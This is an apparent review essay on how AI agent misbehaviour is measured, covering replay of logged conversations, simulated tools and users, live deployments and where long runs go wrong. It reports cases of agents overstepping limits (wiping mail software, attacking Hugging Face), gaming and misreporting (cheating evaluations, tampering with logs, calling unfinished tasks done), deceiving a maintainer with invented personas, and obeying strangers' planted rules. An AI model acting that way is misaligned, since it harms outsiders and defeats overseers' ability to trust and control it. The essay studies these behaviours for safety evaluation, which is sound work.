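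The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the test replies with different software from the live product, which they have since changed. If they are right, the worst errors come from an engineering problem, and reusing old conversations adds fairly little error. The evidence for this comes from neighbouring versions of one model family in one chat product, where old and new conversations should be very similar.

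Traffic also changes while a model is in use. For many behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. This suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks, although some of the variation could have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during this period.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With WildChat, they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% by guessing. They did not test whether any public collection of agent sessions would work as well.

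### Why tools make replay difficult

Many chat replies can be generated and graded without access to any other system, but an agent asked to free disk space needs a disk to work on. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists randomness in the model's own output, changes in outside services and noise in the machine that runs the commands among the obstacles to re-running a past agent session. An evaluator could instead connect the new model to the live systems, but a model inclined to delete databases would then delete real ones during the test.

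Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions between OpenAI's employees and GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each, which can include a long series of commands. GPT-5.4 supplied the results of the commands. It had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could return an identical result
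- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where commands could actually run
- a searchable store of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing

To measure realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two versions of its last turn, and asked which one was real. The judge picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

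This is a large improvement, but a realistic result can still be false. Suppose the agent in the storage example checks which programs connect to the orders database. "No connections" and "one connection, from the billing job" are equally realistic results, but a careful agent would delete the database after the first and keep it after the second. The judge was also the same model as the tool simulator, and the team had tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds. A different judge might detect flaws that this one missed.

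A more direct check compares the rates of misbehaviour with simulated tools to the real rates. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, OpenAI described the simulated rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the method predicted more misbehaviour in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare these predictions with what GPT-5.5 did after release, so chat is the only setting where forecasts have been checked against behaviour after release.

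The aids help least when the new model does something the old one never tried. If GPT-5.4 left a database alone, its session has no record of what dropping the database would have returned. This is less of a problem for measuring a commit rate, because the model has already committed itself once it sends the command. The results of the checks it makes beforehand matter more, and read access can supply many of them. But read access shows the systems as they are on the day of the test, and a database that was idle during the original session may be busy or gone by then.

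### What the forecasts leave out

In the main forecasts, the new model writes one reply and the conversation ends. The estimate therefore leaves out how users would react if the new model asked more questions than the old one or annoyed them in a new way. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. Simulating more turns could matter more for an agent that works for hours and stops to ask for instructions.

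Old traffic also can't include uses that didn't exist when it was recorded. If a company gives its storage agent an email account next month, none of this month's prefixes will let the agent send a confidential file to an outsider. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

Replay also can't reliably measure very rare events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, so it still uses adversarial tests alongside it. Many irreversible mistakes could be at least this rare and still be worth preventing, though an evaluator can oversample risky situations and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

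### Adding a test to a real session

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes LURE, a method by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa that replays a real agent session and adds a test prompt at the end. For example, an evaluator could replay an afternoon of real coding work, then ask the agent to free space on a server that holds a database that may still be needed.

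Evaluators can end a real session with a request of their own, which places a rare decision after a long, untidy history. That history may also make it harder for the agent to recognise the test. Because the evaluator chose the request, the result is a commit rate for that request and can't show how often such requests occur. The request also has to suit the session. Someone who has spent two hours adjusting the layout of a web page seldom turns to database storage in the next message, and would probably explain why if they did.

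A simulated session can be unrealistic even when it starts with real material. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model simulate all later user messages and tool results. They asked the model under test which session was real, the original or the imitation. Even with the better of the team's two techniques, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each chose the imitation less than 20% of the time. OpenAI's tool simulator came much closer to 50%, but it had the original results to work from and had to imitate only the last turn.

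### Simulating the user's reply

When an agent is unsure about a database, the best next step is often to ask the user. The log of an old session has no answer to a question the old agent never asked, and the user's recorded replies may not make sense if the new agent acts differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent off for committing a code change too early. If a new agent waits, the recorded complaint no longer fits. To continue past this point, a replay needs a stand-in for the user, usually another language model.

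*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models simulate users. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. They then replaced the people with 31 simulated users and kept the tasks and the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, and people compared with one another scored 92.7.

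The simulated users were easier to deal with than real ones. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* recounts one exchange in which a person returning an air purifier typed a bare name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, took three turns, wrote in full sentences, and thanked the agent. Simulated users also tended to politely try another approach where people would complain. In a test of irreversible actions, these habits could bias the result in either direction, because a user who volunteers every detail makes it easier for the agent to avoid a mistake, while one who never objects lets more mistakes through.

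These people were playing a part, with a goal the researchers had given them. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied customers who were spending their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service had recorded 2,790 conversations between its AI sales agent and real customers, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen stopped each conversation at several points and had a language model write the customer's next message. To compare it with the real one, a second model rated both from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

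Simulated messages were too willing by an average of 0.40 points for customers who never paid, compared with 0.09 points for those who eventually did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and seemed to be thinking it over in 21.9%. For simulated non-buyers, those shares were 13.5% and 40.1%. The simulators kept discussing the price when a real customer would have said "not now" and left, but they did not invent purchases.

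Some of the difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulator, because it has no information about who will eventually buy. Suppose that at some point in a conversation half of real customers resist and half are interested, and that most of those who resist never buy. A simulator that resists half the time matches the overall proportions, but it will seem too willing compared with the real non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. This can't be the whole explanation, since Chen's simulated customers were slightly too willing even compared with the buyers. When Chen added instructions allowing the simulated customers to lose interest, the overall bias fell to about a fifth of its original size, but the difference between the groups hardly changed and the simulated buyers became too reluctant. Chen concludes that instructions can't solve the problem,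 but the same pattern would appear if they had largely solved it.

Chen's results suggest a gap in tests of agents that ask permission. If the simulated user always answers, the test doesn't show what the agent does when it gets no reply. A real user may be at lunch when the agent asks about a database, and after an hour of silence the agent has to decide whether to carry on.

Kim and colleagues tried to make simulated users more faithful by extracting from each recorded session what the user wanted, what they would accept and what had prompted each request. They tested this on 89 real coding sessions by running one agent that avoided the actions the user had objected to and another that repeated them. With their simulated user, the first agent did better 66.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An earlier design, which sends the user's recorded messages when their conditions are met,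 reached 55.6%. When the new agent left the recorded path, this earlier simulator usually had no suitable message, so it accepted what the agent had done or told it to continue, which an agent waiting for approval would take as a yes. It gave such a response at least once in 96% of its replays.

The study also included only sessions that a new agent could redo without outside services, which probably excluded many situations where an agent could do irreversible harm.

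Scoring simulated users does not reliably identify the poor ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing sets of quality measures on simulated users that had been deliberately spoiled in ten ways, for example by changing their goal or telling them to approve broken work. Each set caught only five or six of the ten faults, and the combined scores were higher for the simulated users who approved broken work than for the unaltered ones. A simulated user who would approve almost any deletion could therefore score well on these measures, and the agent that asked for permission would appear to have deleted the database with the user's consent.

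## The case for observing whole runs and live deployments

To replay an agent's session, an evaluator needs stand-ins for the tools and the user, and a history that a different model produced. Each substitute is a guess about how the world would have responded. The evaluator can instead give the agent a real task, let it work to the end and record what happens. The case for this is that behaviour over long tasks depends on the history an agent creates for itself, the route it chooses, and situations that nobody thought to include in a test.

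A whole run also measures the visit rate, which a decision-point test leaves out, and it can reveal kinds of decision point that the evaluator didn't list. Missing these makes the estimate of damage too low. In the storage example, the company expected ten deleted databases and one leaked file from 10,000 tasks. Suppose that in 1% of tasks the agent also comes across a long calculation filling the disk with temporary files, and that on one visit in five it deletes the files and ruins weeks of work. That adds 20 irreversible acts, nearly twice as many as the two listed kinds together, and more tests about databases and confidential files would not reveal them.

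### Six agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue that existing safety benchmarks are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to a Discord server. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some as an agent's owner and others as strangers, and many tried to make them misbehave.

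The paper describes eleven failures, one from shortly after the two weeks, and five attempts that did not go as the researchers had expected, mostly because the agents resisted. Agents obeyed strangers, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. They disclosed private information, started background processes with no set end, passed a stranger's planted rules on to another agent, and reported unfinished tasks as finished. One agent refused to give out a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it, so a test that only asked for the number would have recorded a refusal.

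The best example of an agent choosing its own route is Ash. A researcher gave Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, but not its content, so the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher pressed further, Ash looked for other ways and suggested resetting its entire email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. Ash wiped its own mail software and reported that the secret was gone. Nobody had asked Ash's owner, who found the email still in the account on the provider's website and had to reinstall the software by hand.

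An evaluator writing a test about secrets would probably put the decision point where the agent could reveal the password. The agent Ash did well at that point but caused damage later, when it lacked a tool and handled a small request in a destructive way. Evaluators can now write a test for that scenario only because someone observed it happening.

Other cases show how much an agent's own history matters. Ash turned away a person posing as its owner, but accepted the same impostor in a new conversation, where it had no record of its earlier suspicions, and deleted its own memory files when asked. In another case, two agents received the same dubious request to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. They later discussed the request in a shared channel, and the one that had complied said it would stop granting such requests. If it kept to this, its commit rate changed within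 days, although the model stayed the same.

Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities rather than estimating how often agents fail. They reason that a single counterexample can show a vulnerability, while showing that a system is robust takes a great deal of evidence. They compare their method to penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Their reasoning justifies reporting individual cases, but the eleven failures and five failed attempts don't mean that agents fail in eleven cases out of sixteen. Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt.

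The agents in the study also did less independent long-horizon work than its two-week length suggests. OpenClaw prompts an agent to check for work every 30 minutes and lets it schedule tasks, but both features often malfunctioned. The agents rarely used them to pursue their own goals, and people started most of the actions. The longest episode began when a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other. They continued for at least nine days, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so it cost little. But an evaluator who stopped after the first exchange would have seen only two agents following instructions, and would have missed the protocol and the background job.

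### 122 runs with access to the internet

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more alarming surprise in July 2026. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

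In 10 of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet outside the scope of the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

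The designers set the challenge inside a simulated network, but the agent's approach led to real people outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. AISI did not foresee this situation, and a decision-point test could have covered it only if the test's author had foreseen it.

The institute's figures give the following breakdown by model.

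| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

As rates, these numbers come to 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are so small that both rates have wide margins of error. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, which may have encouraged it to break them. The mistake doesn't explain every case, since some agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed.

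AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The runs show that these models can act this way without anyone asking them to deceive. An operator whose agents have no open internet access and whose models keep their filters can't use these runs to estimate how many incidents to expect.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour, and they searched all the records using automated scans and expert reading. Recording a whole run is of little use unless somebody examines the record, and examining it three days later can't prevent the actions already taken.

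### An attack that took days

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

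Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board.

An evaluator who stopped after four hours would have found agents cheating on a test, a familiar problem, and would have had little reason to predict an attack on another company. A decision point placed just before the attack would have needed a prefix containing days of messages between agents. (Whether such conduct builds up gradually or follows from a few early choices is a separate question.) Specialists did not predict the attack either. One of the investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The agents also behaved differently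 from one another. A passage quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong forum describes an agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and took no part.

What the public knows about this incident depends on what OpenAI allowed the investigators to see and publish. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. The same commenter objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that official crash investigators have.

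Even full access would leave some questions open. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. The log alone can't show this, because it records only the circumstances that occurred. Researchers could answer the question by building a decision-point test from the log and changing one circumstance. The test would then be based on a real situation that nobody would have invented.

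### How far controlled studies carry over

These incidents happened under unusual conditions, which raises the question of how well more orderly experiments predict real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, found by August 2025, of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI systems, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies cover more than one property, so there are 25 study-property pairs. Three of the reviewers rated each pair on several kinds of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

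A study earned "reasonable" for construct validity if it defined the property precisely, told it apart from similar ones and dealt with duller explanations, such as memorisation or plain obedience to the prompt. For external validity, the criteria were:

- a representative set of models
- conditions close to real deployment
- several ways of prompting the model
- no sign that the researchers had picked convenient scenarios or results
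- results that survive changes to the set-up
- a test or control for models recognising the evaluation, where this could matter

On construct validity, 7 of the 25 pairs were reasonable, 15 called for caution and 3 were insufficient. On external validity, none was reasonable, 24 called for caution and 1 was insufficient. One study that illustrates the reviewers' concern tested 16 models for self-preservation in shutdown scenarios where harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal. A model that acted harmfully might have been solving the scenario as a puzzle instead of trying to survive.

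Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. They stress that the label is not a probability.

The external-validity scores don't distinguish well between studies. The individual reviewers chose "caution" in 65 of their 75 ratings on this criterion, so a fairly realistic simulation and a narrow questionnaire usually received the same score. The review also covers controlled evaluations, so it can't show that live observation would have done better. Live studies tend to give up other requirements to gain realism. *Agents of Chaos* would meet the criterion for realistic conditions, but it used only two models, selected which cases to report, and did not measure how reliably they recur. AISI's runs covered seven models, but in a configuration that the public can't use.

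### What a clean record can prove

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, doubt that any record of behaviour is enough. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB-53. In their reading, these increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that it won't escape human control. Developers mostly offer tests of what the model does. But a model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as one without such an objective, so the record can't show whether the objective exists.

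They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on a bias. For agents, they see four further difficulties: errors compound over long tasks, tools widen the range of possible actions, responsibility is hard to assign when several agents interact, and models may recognise a test. They propose adding evidence from inside the model, for example from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and can be trained to detect deception. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. They say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using only behavioural tests.

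This argument counts against whole runs as well as decision-point tests. The log of a month's work is also a record of behaviour, and a model waiting for an opportunity to misbehave will have a clean log until one comes up.

But an operator usually wants to know how often an agent will fail, which is a more modest question than whether the model has hidden objectives. The storage company, for example, wants to know how many databases it will lose in the next 10,000 tasks. Its record of the last 10,000 is good evidence if the work, the model and the harness stay much the same. The record provides little evidence about what will happen after a change, such as giving the agent an email account or wider permissions, which is when a hidden objective would matter most.

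### Cost, harm to outsiders and missing denominators

Whole runs are an inefficient way to study rare events. In the storage example, the agent deletes a database about once in 1,000 tasks. If each task takes two hours, an evaluator would need to run the agent for 2,000 hours to see one deletion on average, and about 37% of such experiments would show none. Comparing two models, or testing whether a warning helps, would take many times more hours. In a live deployment the agent is doing the work anyway, so observing it mainly requires monitoring, but the company learns of a deletion only after losing a database.

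Live tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. AISI's agents sent messages and files to strangers to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. In the last of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as the owner of the agent Ash and had it email all its contacts a false accusation against a named individual. The recipients did not know that Shapira and colleagues had invented the story, and several wrote to ask about the urgent message. Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties.

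AISI is responding with finer controls on internet access and with monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run. These measures protect outsiders, but they can also limit what a run shows. If the monitor blocks an agent's first message to a stranger, the evaluator learns that the agent tried to send it but not whether it would have gone on to invent false identities. A run that stops at the first forbidden act resembles a decision-point test, except that the agent's own earlier actions led to the decision.

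Company-run simulated worlds, such as Emergence World, also protect outsiders, because every victim is simulated. Many agents can act in them over a long period, respond to one another and build up their own histories. The company can rerun the same world with a different model and count everything that happens, including the times an agent could have done harm and didn't. This makes simulated worlds a good place to look for behaviour that appears only after long interaction.

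Simulated worlds are much less useful for predicting how often agents will do harm in real deployments. Their designers decide how scarce resources are and which harmful acts the software permits, which largely determines how often an agent gets the chance to do harm. A storage company can't use a high rate of theft in a simulated town to predict how many databases it will lose. Agents in one world also influence each other, so a world with a hundred agents may be closer to one observation than to a hundred. And when a company publishes findings from a world it runs itself, readers need to know how many runs it made and which it left out.

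Reports of real incidents come without a count of how many similar jobs agents have done. The coding agent that deleted DataTalks.Club's production database could be one failure in a thousand such jobs or one in ten million, and those rates would call for very different precautions. Failures are also more likely to become public than jobs in which an agent looked at a production database and left it alone.

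Operators could supply the missing denominator from their own logs, but counting deletions would not be enough, because an agent that considers deleting a database but doesn't issues no command that a simple search would find. To estimate the commit rate, someone has to read a random sample of whole trajectories and mark the opportunities the agent did not take. The reviewer needs some idea of what counts as an opportunity, so even this method starts from a list of decision points, though the reviewer can add new ones found in the trajectories.

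## Whether long-run failures come from a few decisions or build up gradually

A list of decision points is only useful if the steps on it account for most of the harm. In a run of 200 steps, an agent deletes, sends or pays for something in perhaps six. Testing those six covers most of the risk if failures depend on what the agent chooses there. But if failures build up through small errors in the other 194, the agent may have a false belief about a database by the time it decides whether to delete it, and a test that supplies a correct history won't show what the agent would do with that belief.

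The damage always happens at a particular step, so the dispute is about where the run went wrong. Suppose the storage agent reads the configuration file at step 12, overlooks the quarterly billing job and writes "orders database: unused" in its notes. At step 60 it deletes the database, which is reasonable given those notes. An evaluator who tests step 60 with a clean history would see the agent check the database's connections first and would conclude that the agent is careful.

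### Steps that change something

The main evidence that failures come from a few decisions is in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which studied three models on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. The paper separates mutating actions, which change the environment (for example by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund), from non-mutating actions, which only gather information. Mutating actions made up 14% to 18% of all steps. For each kind, the researchers compared the number of actions in a run with the number in a successful reference run, and estimated how each additional mismatch changed the odds of success.

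One mutating mismatch multiplied the odds of success by 0.04 to 0.45, depending on the model and task set, while one non-mutating mismatch multiplied them by 0.81 to 0.99. An agent with a 50% chance of success would fall to between 4% and 31% after one mutating mismatch, but would stay at about 45% or higher after a non-mutating one.

This difference comes partly from how τ-bench scores a run, which is mainly on the final state of its database. An extra cancellation therefore almost always fails the task, while an extra search doesn't change the database. The analysis also ignores what the actions contain, so it finds no mismatch when an agent cancels or looks up the wrong booking or customer instead of the right one. In these figures, failures appear at mutating steps, but the mistakes behind them may have started earlier.

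Cuadron and colleagues also tried to prevent the failures, which gives stronger evidence. Before each mutating action, a second model reminded the agent of the relevant rules and asked the simulated user to confirm. For Qwen3-Thinking, on a corrected version of the airline tasks, reminders alone raised the success rate from 58% to 68%, confirmation alone to about 69%, and both together to about 79%. Intervening at fewer than one step in five therefore removed about half of the failures, although the safeguard also trimmed old conversation history, which may explain some of the gain. GPT-5 improved by only 3 points on the same tasks.

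A confirmation request can catch a mistake made much earlier in the run. A user who reads "I am about to cancel your reservation" can object whether the agent has just misjudged the request or misread a page forty steps ago. This makes state-changing steps a good place for a safeguard. In a real run, the safeguard acts on the agent's actual history, including any earlier mistakes. A decision-point test starts from a supplied history, so it catches an earlier mistake only if that history contains it.

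### The last state that good and bad runs share

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) looked for where a run leaves the path to success. They built ten websites that log every meaningful state, such as which product page is open and which filters are on, and gave six web agents 1,800 tasks. They then lined up successful and failed runs of the same task to find the "bifurcation point", the last state both runs visited before diverging.

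A failed run can diverge there from the successful run in three ways. It can take a wrong branch, continue when the successful run finishes, or take the final action while the successful run is still looking, which the researchers call a premature commit. The final action might be making a booking or just adding a bag to a shopping cart, so a premature commit may be reversible.

When agents took a wrong branch, their first wrong step was most often opening the wrong item's page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). In premature commits, agents mostly skipped opening an item's details or moving to another page. The smaller specialist models also skipped a search in 10% to 16% of these cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest agents.

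Most of these steps change nothing on the website. Their importance is compatible with Cuadron and colleagues' finding that non-mutating steps hardly matter, because that study measured the effect of taking too many or too few such steps. One search more or less makes little difference, but looking at the wrong item can lead the agent to apply its final action to the wrong target.

Chung and colleagues' overall results also suggest that many failures start before the final action. On 91.0% of tasks, the last item Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened before first trying to finish was the correct one, and it completed 93.7% of those tasks. About 60% of its failures therefore came from not finding the right item, and the rest from the final stage. The split was about the same for GPT-5.4, but for the four weaker agents, roughly 80% to 85% of failures came from not finding the item. A test that began with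 the correct item on the screen would miss all the failures to find it.

A bifurcation point is weaker evidence than it seems that the decision made there caused the failure. An agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back with one click, so the failed run had later chances to recover. Two agents can also reach the same page after reading different things, and that earlier reading may explain why their next steps differ. Inspecting items also helps more in these tasks than in most real ones, because many of the tasks include decoys that differ from the target only in a detail shown on the item's own page.

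Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use "commitment" to describe a model's internal activity. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar this activity was across runs at the same step. When it was similar by the fourth step, the runs also tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). This fits the idea that a run's course is often settled early, but runs that had retrieved similar text also had similar internal activity, and little of the correlation remained after allowing for that. Confidently wrong runs looked much like correct ones. The agents could only search, read and answer, so the result concerns how stable their behaviour is and doesn't show that settling early causes harm.

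### Success over longer tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and any error ruins the task, then its chance of completing H steps is

P(success) = r^H

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. On this view, long runs fail because every step carries a small risk, and the risk is not concentrated in a few steps.

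*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this formula on nine models and four kinds of synthetic task, using 10,664 runs. The formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In one kind of task, the agent has to follow a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each point and learn where the next one is. The table shows how often five of the models reached the end of the chain.

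| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All nine models are small or old, so these numbers can't predict when current agents will fail. The results stop at 16 steps because the budget for this task ran out before Mittal could complete the longest condition.

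Success on this task fell faster than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5 72B had a success rate of 87% at eight steps, from which the formula predicts about 76% at sixteen, but its actual rate was 13%. Mittal found that accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Agents may get worse as they go on, or the drop may result from a single mistake, because an agent that takes a wrong turn on a chain will probably get the later steps wrong too. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

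Mittal also uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates for well-known benchmarks, including 42% for eight-step tasks. The formula gives 2% for that case, so the projections are not usable.

Even a perfect fit to the formula wouldn't show that failures build up gradually. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, 15 of which change something. If it gets each of those 15 right 97% of the time and never makes a serious mistake elsewhere, it succeeds on 63% of tasks. An agent that is 99.54% reliable at every one of the 100 steps also succeeds on 63%. If the task doubles in length with the same mix of steps, both fall to 40%. Their success rates decline almost identically as tasks get longer, but testing only the steps that change something would cover all of the first agent's risk and 15% of the second's. A single error ruins each failed run in both cases, so the important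 difference for an evaluator is whether the fatal steps are of a kind that can be recognised in advance.

### Drift away from the goal

Agents can also gradually stop pursuing the goal they were given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then emails and news articles pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. No message directly told it to change goals. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random seeds and measured

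drift = share of budget spent in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting, but every model drifted somewhat. When the goal was profit and the instructions only stated it, drift under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. No single purchase in such a run is a disaster, so each would probably look acceptable if tested alone.

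In another version, the agent pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its original one, which meant selling the shares it had bought in the meantime. Arike and colleagues measured how much it failed to sell. An agent that fails this way takes no harmful action that a decision-point test could catch, because the harm comes from keeping those shares quarter after quarter.

The experiment is better evidence that pressure can erode goals than that length alone does. The measure also covers all purchases so far, so it may make drift look more gradual than it is. If an agent suddenly abandoned its goal halfway through, its score would still rise gradually. A single email could cause such a switch, and a decision-point test could reproduce that.

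### Early mistakes that nobody corrects

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that fits neither pattern well. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it, so the failure is concentrated in that sense. But few test writers would think of renaming an account as a dangerous decision, and the agent spent most of the run waiting, with no further mistake that stood out.

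Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and identify the earliest error in each run whose consequences reached the final failure. The median position of this error was 18% of the way through the run. In 71 runs, the first thing to go wrong was a plan, a belief or something else the agents took to be true about the task. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

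For 88 of the 95 runs, people had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the agent had usually only been acting, at the marked step, on a wrong assumption that was already in the plan.

The agents had a chance to correct these errors in 68 of the 95 runs, because evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of those runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to signs of trouble, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that caused the problem, so it came back in another form.

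This suggests that one early mistake is often enough to ruin a run if nothing later corrects it. It doesn't show how often early mistakes ruin runs, because every run in the sample failed, and successful runs may contain just as many errors that agents noticed and fixed. No person checked a sample of Claude's readings, apart from the comparison with the existing labels. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the evidence concerns wrong answers and stalled tasks and applies only indirectly to deleted databases.

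### Letting each choice run to the end

A next-action test can't show whether an agent would correct a mistake or make a new one later. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, developed a way to find out by branching from a saved moment. They used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated user. The method has four steps:

1. Stop a run at a decision point and save the state of the environment.
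2. Make a separate copy for each type of action permitted there: asking the user, searching for information, making a change that can be undone, or making one that can't.
3. Force the agent to take that type of action for one turn, but let it choose the details.
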